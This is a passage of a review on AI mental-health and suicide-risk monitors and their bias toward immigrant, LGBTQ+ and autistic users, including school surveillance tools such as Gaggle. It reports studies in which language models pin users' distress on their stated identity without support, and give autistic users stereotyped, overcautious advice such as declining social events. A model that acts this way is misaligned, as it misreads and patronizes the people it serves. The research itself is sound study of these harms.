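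That case also raises a doubt about the standard itself, because Aquilina and colleagues measure agreement with a community, not clinical accuracy, as they acknowledge. A community that values toughness may have learned to call serious suffering ordinary. Among the 240 unfiltered posts, outsiders judged 86% of the veterans' distressed posts to be requests for support, while veterans judged 63% to be. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The veterans may understand their own forum better, or they may be applying the same stoicism that keeps some of its members from getting help. If stoicism did distort the veterans' ratings, a monitor trained on those ratings would learn a label bias that came from inside the group. The study can't settle this, because nobody followed up with the people who wrote the posts.

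### "I'm an immigrant"

Users also tell chatbots who they are without being asked. Early audits looked for signs that models then treated them worse. *Can AI Relate* (2024) gave GPT-4 posts that stated or implied that the writer was a Black or White man or woman, and measured the empathy of its replies. According to Aquilina and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 showed less empathy towards Black writers than White ones. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2025 audit by Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude in which four language models read psychiatric case descriptions that named the patient's race, hinted at it or left it out. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but the recommended treatment often changed when the patient was African American.

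In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They took 654 Reddit posts by people with suicidal thoughts, 153 posts that expressed distress but didn't mention suicide, and 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. They excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status. Then they added one sentence to the start of each post and changed nothing else. The sentence named one of nine marginalized identities ("I'm an immigrant", "I'm Black") or one of four majority identities ("I'm straight", "I'm White"). They also tried "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher" to test whether any personal detail would have the same effect. Six models answered every version: two commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o-mini), three small general-purpose open-weight models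 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4-mini), and one medical model (MedGemma 1.5 4B).

The user's identity barely affected whether a model recognized the suicide risk. Phi-4-mini did so in about 50% of its replies and Gemini in 96% to 98%, but within each model the rate differed by less than two percentage points between marginalized and majority identities. Each model also offered crisis lines to both groups at nearly identical rates, and none refused more often to engage with marginalized users.

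This result is encouraging but limited, because the test's suicidal posts are all ones that a language model can already recognise. Goel and colleagues had a language model screen each post twice with a standard suicide questionnaire, and kept a suicidal post only if both passes found suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This screening would probably have excluded posts that hint at suicide in the idiom of a particular community, and knowing the user's identity could matter most in those cases.

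The effect appeared in how often the models presented the user's identity as a reason for the distress, which no post had done. GPT-5-nano classified the replies, and one of the researchers checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with 49. Gemini made this link in 4.6% of replies to the suicidal posts and 8.7% of replies to the self-harm posts when the identity was marginalized, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% when it was a majority identity. Qwen's rates were almost the same as Gemini's. The gap was much smaller in GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and Llama, and Phi-4-mini almost never made the link.

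The next table pools the results from all six models. It also shows how often they offered help meant for that group, such as the Trevor Project, a helpline for young LGBTQ people. In each cell, the first figure is for the suicidal posts and the second is for the self-harm posts.

| Opening sentence | Links distress to identity | Offers help for that group |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm an immigrant." | 5.1% / 11.4% | 0.8% / 2.9% |
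| "I'm trans." | 3.5% / 5.7% | 19.0% / 27.5% |
| "I'm Black." | 2.1% / 3.0% | 8.3% / 11.6% |
| "I'm disabled." | 1.4% / 3.3% | 0.7% / 1.8% |
| "I'm Muslim." | 0.3% / 0.4% | 8.7% / 15.5% |
| "I'm White." | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| No added sentence | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 0.3% |

The models linked distress to identity most often for immigrants, yet hardly ever suggested a service meant for them. On the self-harm posts, Gemini made the link in 34% of its replies to immigrants. The rate for posts with no added sentence was 0.6%. Those posts disclosed no identity, so this figure roughly estimates the judge's error rate, and the figures for Muslim users are no higher. The overall gap was wider in posts that expressed distress without mentioning suicide, at 5.8% for marginalized identities and 0.3% for majority ones, perhaps because the models speculate less about causes in an emergency.

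When the same post is sent with different stated identities, the replies may differ by only a phrase. One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent and a relationship. When the post began with "I'm White", the model mentioned "financial worries", but when it began with "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote "your immigration status" instead. In another case, a married woman was ashamed of her emotions, and the model replied as if she were ashamed of her bisexuality. The clinicians in Kleinman and Benson's essay made the same mistake when they attributed the Mexican bus driver's difficulties to his culture.

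### Sympathy that replaces the person's account

Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering", a term they take from a study of how medical students wrote about refugee patients. The students were sympathetic but portrayed their patients mainly through the hardships they assumed refugees had. The kindness makes the error hard to catch. A reply that says Black people often have to be "the strong one" reads as insight, and replies score higher on common measures of empathy when they interpret the user's experience. Guesses like these may therefore account for some of the apparent progress since the GPT-4 audit.

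The models have a reasonable defence. People tend to mention what they think is relevant, so a message that opens with "I'm an immigrant" and then describes despair does suggest a connection. Discrimination also harms mental health, and some users would feel understood if a chatbot brought it up. Goel and colleagues accept that an unsupported explanation can still be true, and they didn't ask any users how the replies felt.

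The defence doesn't explain the whole pattern. "I'm a student" is just as prominent at the start of a message, and study is a common source of stress, yet the models hardly ever linked the distress to being a student. They made such links for particular groups, and stated many of them as facts when they could have asked.

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, found much the same in the ChatGPT app (version 5.3, March 2026). They asked it 50 questions that people had sent to a counselling site, each in three versions: as written, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer was, for instance, lesbian or transgender. The answers were about equally complete and supportive in every version, but those for LGBTQIA+ writers contained substantially more assumptions the question didn't support, and occasionally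 a stereotype.

Callihoo and colleagues ran every version three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared even once, so their results are better evidence that the behaviour occurs than of how often it does. The wording also differed slightly between groups. In the published example, the straight writer says "I identify as straight" and the other says "I am a lesbian". Still, two teams using different models and questions reached similar results, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. Other researchers have reported that models give stereotyped advice to users who disclose that they are autistic.

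### What clinicians' instructions removed

Goel and colleagues also tested a longer prompt they developed with a clinician. It tells the model to judge silently whether the user is in crisis, at elevated risk or neither, and gives steps for each level. In a crisis, the reply should express concern, acknowledge the distress in a sentence or two, give the emergency and crisis numbers, encourage the user to contact someone trusted, and ask whether they are safe. The reply should stay under about 150 words and contain no counselling or general advice.

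With this prompt, the share of replies linking distress to a marginalized identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. The models also gave crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. Disability was the main exception on the suicidal posts. The share of Qwen's replies linking distress to disability fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, and MedGemma's share rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

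The prompt contains nothing about identity, stereotypes or bias. It probably worked because a short reply with a fixed list of steps leaves no room for theories about why someone is suffering. This would also explain why the models engaged less with identity of any kind. The prompt lists only general emergency services and the national crisis line, so a transgender teenager is probably less likely to hear about a helpline run for people like them. This tradeoff seems worthwhile in an emergency, but less so for someone who wants to talk about loneliness after moving abroad and who mentioned the move because it matters.

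### Detection, errors and explanations

For suicidal messages in plain English, the choice of model affects detection far more than the user's stated identity does. Recognition of risk differed by over 45 points between Phi-4-mini and Gemini, but by under two points between identities. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* mentions a similar spread in an earlier test, where ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ranged from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy at recognizing major depression in written cases. An operator worried about missing Black or immigrant users should therefore first check that the monitor finds suicidal people at all, and then test it on messages less explicit than those Goel and colleagues used.

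Telling a model to read as a member of a community changes the type of error it makes more than the number of errors. The model raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases, and whether this helps depends on what happens after an alert. If the alert only displays a helpline banner, missed cases do more harm than false alarms. If the alert leads to a call to a student's parents, reducing false alarms may matter more. Models with and without the instruction have to be compared on labelled messages from each community, because the instruction made ratings worse on the men's forum but slightly improved them elsewhere.

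A stated identity can affect a model's explanation in ways that an alert count can't reveal. In a monitor that only produces a score, a false explanation may do no harm. But suppose a monitor also writes a summary for a human reviewer, and the summary attributes a student's despair to immigration status when the student wrote about rent and an operation. An audit would record a correct alert, but the reviewer might send the student to the wrong office. Goel and colleagues recommend that models distinguish acknowledging an identity from claiming that it explains anything, and ask when they don't know. A question such as "Does being an immigrant have anything to do with this?" leaves the answer to the user, much as the Cultural Formulation Interview does.

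## Neurodivergent users

Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), have minds that work differently from most people's. Most of the research relevant to risk monitors concerns autism, a lifelong condition that affects social communication and often involves repetitive behaviour. Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of the suicidal behaviours questionnaire*, surveyed 308 adults diagnosed with autism and 268 non-autistic adults. Of the autistic adults, 37% had attempted suicide, compared with 9% of the others. Both groups were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for all autistic people, but studies of deaths also find a higher risk of suicide among them. A monitor that misreads autistic users would therefore fail people who are more likely than most to need it.

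### Why the usual signs may mislead

Many monitors look for words about feelings, but people with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, combined 15 studies and found alexithymia in 49.9% of autistic people and 4.9% of others. A later meta-analysis, *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, puts the figures at 41.0% and 4.9%.

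*Alexithymia in autism* describes autistic people who, when asked how they know they are happy, answer with an outward fact such as "because it's my birthday". A distressed person with the same habit might write that a flatmate has moved out and the evenings are quiet, without mentioning loneliness. A model using the prompt in *Lost in Delusion* to rate self-disclosed emotional distress would probably give that message a low score.

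Alexithymia is still a poor reason to treat all autistic users alike. About half of them don't have it, and *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* cites rates of 17% to 45.7% among patients with other psychiatric conditions. If 1.9% of people are autistic, the percentages from Kinnaird and colleagues imply that about 58 in every 1,000 people have alexithymia, and about 10 of those 58 are autistic. A monitor that learned to recognize distress in plain accounts of events could help all 58. If it did so only for users with an autism label, it would miss about 48 of them.

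Autistic people may also hide their distress. Masking, or camouflaging, means suppressing autistic behaviour or copying other people's to fit in. Greig, Coundouris and Henry (2026), in *Autistic Traits and Camouflaging*, combined 50 studies of 16,895 people and found that those with more autistic traits mask more. In a 2021 survey by Cassidy and colleagues, people who masked more reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The correlation was weak among autistic and possibly autistic adults (0.23) and slightly stronger among non-autistic adults (0.31), so the link isn't limited to autism. *Measuring Social Camouflaging in Individuals with High Functioning Autism*, a literature review, found only one validated questionnaire on masking and no agreement about whether masking leads to distress or distress leads to masking. The research mostly concerns how people behave around others, and they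 may mask less when they type to a machine.

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes autistic users who mask by having ChatGPT soften their emails. One of them wants to write "Look, I contacted you about this 3 times", and ChatGPT makes it more courteous. If a pupil did the same, a school monitoring system that scanned the email would be scoring ChatGPT's tone rather than the pupil's.

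Little research supports the belief that autistic people write in a formal or pedantic way. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, point out that diagnostic guides list such language as a sign of autism, but that most studies cover speech and children. They tested whether software mistakes autistic people's writing for a machine's by running 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to spot GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they used only longer posts and cut each to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

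That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and Chambers and Kelley had to guess who was autistic from the forum where they posted. The posts from autism forums were no more predictable or uniform than the others, which counts against the popular explanation that autistic prose is formulaic. The result comes from an AI-text detector rather than a distress monitor, but it suggests that a classifier can treat autistic writers slightly differently for reasons nobody has identified.

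Cassidy and colleagues asked people how long their intense thoughts of ending their lives typically last in a day. Among those who gave a duration, 27% of the autistic adults and 16% of the non-autistic adults said five hours or more. The comparison is rough, because the autistic group was more severely suicidal overall. The finding supports asking suicidal people how long the thoughts last, but not treating repetitive thinking in itself as a warning sign, since many autistic people return to a subject repeatedly because they enjoy it.

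Much less is known about ADHD. Chambers and Kelley cite an observation that people with ADHD often react strongly to rejection and struggle to regulate their emotions. If so, a desperate message after a quarrel could be hard to interpret, but the observation comes from work on false accusations of cheating, not on risk monitors. About 14% of the autistic adults in the 2021 survey also had ADHD, but the main results don't separate them from the rest. Designers don't yet have a good basis for applying the findings on autism to people with ADHD alone.

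### A standard questionnaire, read differently

Literal reading shows more clearly in how autistic adults answer questions about suicide. The Suicidal Behaviours Questionnaire-Revised (SBQ-R), a four-question form widely used in research, asks whether people have ever considered or attempted suicide, how often they thought of it in the past year, whether they have told anyone they might do it, and how likely they are to attempt it "someday". In *Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults*, Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2020) gave the form to 188 autistic adults and 183 adults from the general population, then interviewed 15 of the autistic adults as they filled it in.

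Eleven of the 15 had trouble with the last question. One said that "someday" could mean "next week or thirty years from now". Nine had trouble with the first question, which offers no answer between a brief passing thought and a plan. Some people had thought seriously about suicide without planning it, and one wanted to know what a plan was. Nine also had trouble with the question on frequency, where the highest answer is five or more times in a year. Six doubted that the question about telling others was relevant, in some cases because they had nobody to tell. A chatbot that asks "Do you have a plan?" could get a "no" from someone in danger who isn't sure what counts as a plan.

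The researchers also tested whether each question was equally closely tied to suicidality in the two groups. They used a model in which a person's answer to question i is

answer_i = τ_i + λ_i × θ + error

Here θ is how suicidal the person is, τ_i is the question's starting level, and λ_i, called the loading, is how steeply the answer rises with θ. If λ_i differs between groups, the question has a form of differential item functioning, and researchers can't safely compare the groups' total scores. The loading for the "someday" question was 0.86 among autistic adults and 0.80 in the general population, a clear difference (p = 0.001). The question about telling others had loadings of 0.69 and 0.71. The paper treats this as a second difference, but it did not pass the stricter of the two tests.

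The question that gave autistic adults the most trouble was therefore also the one most closely tied to the rest of their answers. The researchers later suggested that people may have answered it by thinking about their past actions. Only the interviews gave a reason to reword the question, but a designer who hadn't also seen the statistics might have deleted it.

### Rewriting it with autistic adults

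The team kept the question but reworded it. They drafted a new version of the form, the SBQ-ASC (for "autism spectrum conditions"), and refined it through interviews with nine autistic adults and a survey of 251 people who were autistic or awaiting assessment. They then tested it in the 2021 survey, which also included 113 people who suspected they were autistic.

| SBQ-R | Difficulty | SBQ-ASC |
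|---|---|---|
| Lifetime answers jump from a passing thought to a plan | No place for serious thoughts without a plan | Adds "seriously thought about" |
| Frequency stops at five or more times a year | Far too low for some people | Goes up to one or more times a day |
| No question on duration | Leaves out thoughts that last for hours | Asks how long intense thoughts last |
| Likelihood of an attempt "someday" | Requires predicting the future | Asks how likely people are to act on intense thoughts when they have them, with an optional visual aid |
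| Whether they have told someone | Asks two things at once | Separates thoughts, future attempts and past attempts, and asks people who told nobody why |

Scores on the new form were stable over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.93 between the first and second attempts. At the recommended cut-off, the form correctly identified 82% of the autistic and possibly autistic adults who had attempted suicide and 81% of those who had not, partly because it asks about past attempts. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.88, so the rewrite did not greatly change who scored high. The new version was more closely related to anxiety than the old one (0.46 against 0.39) but not to depression (0.55 against 0.57). Autistic adults found the new version clear, and it covers experiences the old one left out. These are better arguments for it than the statistical results, and they are enough to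 justify a separate form for research.

The SBQ-ASC rests on generalizations about autistic people, but it doesn't raise anyone's score for being autistic. For example, it asks whether suicidal thoughts last for hours, and someone who has no such thoughts scores zero on that question. It also worked much the same way for people who only suspected they were autistic, so people can benefit from the clearer wording without a diagnosis.

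Cassidy and colleagues also tested their generalizations and reported the one that failed. Some interviewees had described attempting suicide without a plan, so the team predicted that this would be more common among autistic people. Among adults who had attempted suicide, 17% of the autistic group and 13% of the non-autistic group said they had no plan, but the difference was not significant. Only 23 of the non-autistic adults had made an attempt, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, a designer who had built a monitor directly from the interviews would have relied on a claim that this survey didn't support.

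Of the people who had ever been suicidal, about 73% of the autistic adults and 49% of the non-autistic adults had told someone, so the idea that autistic people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves should also be treated with caution. The difference may be because more of the autistic group had been seriously suicidal. Among those who had not told anyone, 29% of autistic adults said they weren't sure how to express their thoughts and 29% worried about the consequences for themselves, compared with 10% and 12% of non-autistic adults. A monitor that alerts other people may therefore confirm the fear that kept some autistic users silent.

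The researchers recommend the SBQ-ASC for research only, and warn against using it to predict future attempts or to compare autistic people with others. Most of the autistic adults who tested it were white women diagnosed as adults, and none of this work covers children or people with an intellectual disability. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors in People on the Autism Spectrum* reports that clinics can feasibly give the ASQ, a short suicide screen, to young people with developmental disabilities, but that the screen still lacks validation for autistic youth.

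### Advice to users who say they are autistic

When a user says "I am autistic", a language model has to infer what that means for the user, unless it asks. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how this disclosure affected the advice of six models, all since replaced by newer ones. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes about autistic people. In the dilemma for introversion, a user who is drained after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. The models produced 120 variations of each dilemma and then chose between the two options, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Other prompts named the trait itself, such as being introverted. The experiment collected 345,000 responses.

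The researchers measured the size of each shift as

gap = |P(option, autism disclosed) − P(option, not disclosed)| / the larger of the two

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline social invitations 74.4% of the time when they said they were autistic and 15.5% of the time when they didn't, a relative gap of 0.79. A rise from 5% to 10% would count as a gap of 0.50, so a large gap doesn't always mean that many answers changed. The table shows the four stereotypes with the most consistent effects.

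| Stereotype | Advice after disclosure | Models with a significant shift | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Decline social events | 6 of 6 | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Obsessive | Stick with the familiar | 6 of 6 | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Aromantic | Don't go on the date | 5 of 6 | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Dangerous | Avoid confrontation | 5 of 6 | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Disclosure hardly mattered in the dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness and honesty, where no gap was above 0.06. The models also didn't simply treat "autistic" as a synonym for "introverted" or "obsessive". When Wohn and colleagues compared the effects of disclosing autism and stating the trait, the average correlation ranged from 0.01 for Qwen3 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-V3. A general tendency to be cautious with autistic users would fit these results better than 12 separate stereotypes.

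The 11 autistic adults the researchers interviewed disagreed about whether the models' extra caution toward autistic users was a fault. One "really appreciated" it and didn't want a chatbot to push them into something that would lead to burnout. Another said, "It's not helping you be you." When a model advised an autistic user against asking someone out, one interviewee was furious and feared that such advice could do real harm, while another thought it made some sense. Some interviewees found the caution helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

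Reading a model's explanation changed some interviewees' views of its advice. One had assumed that the model's reasoning was condescending, but softened after reading that the advice was meant to keep the user comfortable. Such explanations make advice easier to accept but don't improve it. Most interviewees would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic, and only one would not. Some preferred to describe relevant traits, such as finding social situations hard, which gives the model specific information and lets the user decide what matters.

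Wohn and colleagues studied advice rather than risk detection, but the two may be connected. In the 2021 survey, autistic and possibly autistic adults who felt they didn't belong tended to be more suicidal, with a correlation of 0.38. Advice to stay home may suit someone who is exhausted tonight, but it may harm a lonely person who hears it every week. A monitor built on the same assumptions might also classify withdrawal from friends as normal for an autistic user, though the experiment didn't test for this.

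### Myths and voices

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) suggest in *When Machines Get It Wrong* that language models may give stereotyped advice because they rate more myths about autism as true than people do. They gave the same 28 statements, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", to 178 adults in Spain and to the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models.

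This study is weak evidence that models repeat myths about autism more than people do, though models may well repeat them. The paper's results for single statements imply that the human participants were wrong only about 24% of the time. Their average agreement with all the statements, true and false, was about 37%, which is close to the reported "error rate". If the researchers averaged agreement in this way for the models too, a higher figure could partly reflect more agreement with true statements. Readers can't check this because the paper gives no results for the models on single statements.

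A flat voice is a familiar sign of depression, but some autistic people speak that way when nothing is wrong, so monitors that analyze speech may wrongly flag them. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier critiques that emotion recognition treats autistic ways of speaking as symptoms, and that voice analysis may label autistic speech "monotonous" or "atypical". It gives no error rates, so the size of the problem is unknown. The paper's interviews with 16 people who build human-like AI suggest that few developers are looking for it, since nearly all had overlooked what their systems might teach users and other developers about normal communication.

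### No public audit

No published audit of a deployed distress monitor seems to report results for neurodivergent users. Vendors of school software and other commercial products may have run tests they haven't published.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash but reports only overall results. It found 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the chatbot's safety classifier had missed, although the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but even 20,000 conversations would provide little evidence about autistic users. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1%. If 2% of the 20,000 conversations came from autistic people and the same 1% applied to them, the audit would include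 about four relevant cases, or 16 if their rate were four times as high.

Developers also rarely know which users are autistic, and inferring it from people's writing would be unreliable and intrusive. It would be better to recruit autistic adults who agree to share their messages, ask them directly about suicidal thoughts using questions they helped write, and compare their answers with the monitor's alerts. *Protocol for socioecological study of autism, suicide risk, and mental health care* (Marlow, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study that will combine machine learning with community consultation to find out what raises autistic people's risk. The results could help designers choose better features, but the study won't test any existing monitor.

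## False alarms and missed cases in schools and online services

Even if an audit found that a monitor made mistakes equally often for autistic students and everyone else, the mistakes could still harm one group more. A false alarm may lead to a short talk with a counselor for one student, but to a police visit for another, or a call to parents who didn't know their child was gay. A missed case may mean that nobody offers the student help.

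A simple rule from decision theory shows how these costs bear on the threshold. Let p be the chance that a student is at risk, b the good an alert does if the student is at risk, and c the harm it does if not. On average, an alert does more good than harm when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Suppose, in invented units, that b is 50 for everyone and c is 1 for most students. For those students, an alert is worthwhile when the risk is above about 2%. For students whom a false alarm would expose to hostile parents, c might be 5, which raises the threshold to about 9%. A monitor that alerts at 2% for everyone could be equally accurate in both groups, but its alerts would do more harm than good to students in the second group whose risk is between 2% and 9%.

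A school could hardly set a separate threshold for gay students, because it would need a list of them. But it can lower c, the harm of a false alarm, for everyone, for example by having a counselor talk to the student before anyone calls home. The benefit of a correct alarm, b, can also change, and it is small in a school where no counselor is free to respond.

Students who write more monitored messages are also more likely to face a false alarm, even if the error rate per message is the same for everyone. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss found that 12 of 14 school monitoring companies advertise monitoring around the clock, and noted that students who have only a school device are watched more heavily. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. A student who writes 1,000 messages a year on a school laptop has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that year, compared with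 about 39% for a student who writes 5,000 because the laptop is the only computer at home.

### Alerts counted by school districts

Vendors rarely publish error rates, so most of the available figures come from journalists. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) used public records from Lawrence, Kansas, and school board meetings in Polk County, Florida. In March 2025, The Hechinger Report published several newsrooms' investigation of schools in Vancouver, Washington, and Owasso, Oklahoma. All four districts used Gaggle.

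| District | Period | Alerts | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver | 1 year | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10% of enrollment |
| Owasso | 1 school year | Nearly 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalization cases |

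Only Lawrence has a measured false-alarm rate. If the officials judged the alerts correctly, a little over one-third were true positives. Gaggle's reviewers normally check flagged items before alerting the school, so the false alarms are probably errors that remained after human review. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

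The Lawrence figure covers alerts of every kind, including suspected nudity, so the rate for suicide alerts alone could be better or worse. School officials, not clinicians, judged the alerts. A log of alerts also doesn't show how many distressed students the software missed, and the published figures don't separate students by race, disability or sexuality.

Comparing districts by their alert rates can be misleading. Gaggle flagged about one in ten Vancouver students in a year, while Polk County's safety program received roughly one alert a year for every 800 students. Teenagers in the two places can't differ that much. The Polk figure probably includes only the alerts that reached safety officers.

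The public evidence on GoGuardian, another large vendor, is older or less detailed. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reported that GoGuardian's early keyword matching produced thousands of extraneous alerts, which led the company to add AI. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026) cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that GoGuardian's false alarms outnumber its accurate ones, but gives no counts.

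Outsiders who want better figures may have to go to court. Student journalists in Lawrence asked their district for records about Gaggle and the similar program that replaced it, and the district tried to charge them almost $13,000. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the district had not acted in good faith. The students' wider lawsuit, in which they argue that the monitoring is an unconstitutional search, was still under way in late July.

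### When an alert reaches police or parents

The harm an alert does depends largely on how adults respond. In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican, and she typed a joke about killing "all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. A new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and didn't let her family speak to her until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". This alert was for a threat, but the same products also scan for signs of distress.

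In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to a case under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation against a person's will. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic, so even a correct alert can do harm. Some of the 72 students in these cases may have been in real danger, so the number of cases doesn't measure either successes or false alarms.

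The same is true of outing, the disclosure of someone's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent. In Vancouver, reporters found that alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. That alert may have been accurate about the self-harm. In 2023, the board voted to stop using Gaggle.

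Fear of alerts can cause missed cases. A girl in Owasso told reporters that after learning about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A Vancouver counselor called the software "good for catching suicide and self-harm" but said that students find a workaround once they know it flags them. Students who would be harmed most by an alert have the strongest reason to write elsewhere. If they do, the monitor's sensitivity will fall furthest in the groups most hurt by its false alarms, although nobody seems to have measured this.

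### What students and teachers report

Every year, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, surveys American students, parents and teachers about monitoring. For *Out of Step*, Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12. Among those whose schools used monitoring, 18% of LGBTQ+ students said it had outed them or a student they knew, compared with 10% of other students. LGBTQ+ students were also more than 15 percentage points more likely to say that they or someone they knew had got into trouble because of it.

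The 18% is not the share of students whom monitoring outed. A whole class may know about one outed student, and LGBTQ+ students probably have more LGBTQ+ friends whose outing they could hear about. Popular accounts tend to miss this distinction. Jackson writes that 29% to 30% of LGBTQ students in monitored schools "reported being outed", a figure that may come from an earlier survey with a similar question.

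*Out of Step* reports that when an adult confronted students about something the software had flagged, 33% of those with a formal disability plan got into trouble for how they reacted, compared with 27% of other students. Equal error rates would not remove this difference, because it arises after the alert. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adds that in CDT's research, special education teachers were more likely than other teachers to know of students whom the police had contacted because of monitoring.

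CDT's next survey found that these harms had not become more common in the 2024–25 school year (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025, *Hand in Hand*). About 89% of teachers said that their school monitored students, but only half of parents knew whether their child's school did. About 6% or 7% of students and teachers in monitored schools reported that immigration enforcement had contacted a student because of something the software detected. Even a mistaken alert could therefore be disastrous for a child in an undocumented family.

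These surveys are good evidence that alerts have unequal consequences, but they can't show whether the software makes more mistakes about LGBTQ+ or disabled students, because no one checked whether the alerts that respondents reported were correct.

### Students reached in time

School staff also describe students whom monitoring helped. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Vancouver counselor told The Hechinger Report that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked wrote messages on a monitored account, knowing a staff member would read them. The former superintendent described this as the student's way of asking for help.

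These accounts are credible, and it would be surprising if thousands of suicide alerts had never led staff to a student in danger. But staff can't know what would have happened without the software, since a friend or teacher might have noticed too. They also don't hear about the students it missed. In the Durham trial, most staff found Gaggle helpful, but the board dropped it at the end.

A 2023 review by the research organization RAND found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from school monitoring. According to K-12 Dive, RAND still considered monitoring a potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide, while the people it interviewed worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy. Report co-author Benjamin Boudreaux said that more alerts won't improve prevention in schools without enough counselors. Vancouver's latest contract cost $328,036 for three years,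 about as much as employing one more counselor.

Data from a single district could not show whether monitoring prevents suicides. If 7 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year, Vancouver's school district, with roughly 22,000 students, would average one or two deaths a year. Even a large effect would take decades to detect. Researchers would have to compare many districts that start monitoring at different times.

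Vendors have enough data for research on this scale. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used records from Bark, which monitored more than 5 million children's school accounts, to examine whether online behaviour is linked to later suicidal behaviour. Such a link would support the idea that students' writing contains useful warnings, but it would not show that sending those warnings to schools saves lives.

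How a system responds to a detected risk is easier to test. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes Alongside, a chatbot that asks students about a detected risk before it tells their school. If the student confirms a severe problem, the bot asks how serious it is, gives a crisis line, helps write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says the bot was wrong, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This spares students who were joking or writing fiction a call home. But a frightened student in immediate danger can also say the bot was wrong, and then wait up to a day for the clinician's review.

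### Dialect, reclaimed words and accounts of racism

Online services also scan messages for hate and abuse, and these filters can wrongly flag messages from the people they are meant to protect. The best-known early evidence is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). Classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The team traced this to the human labels in the training data. When they told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers were less likely to call it offensive. In that experiment, information about a group reduced false alarms by helping people interpret the words.

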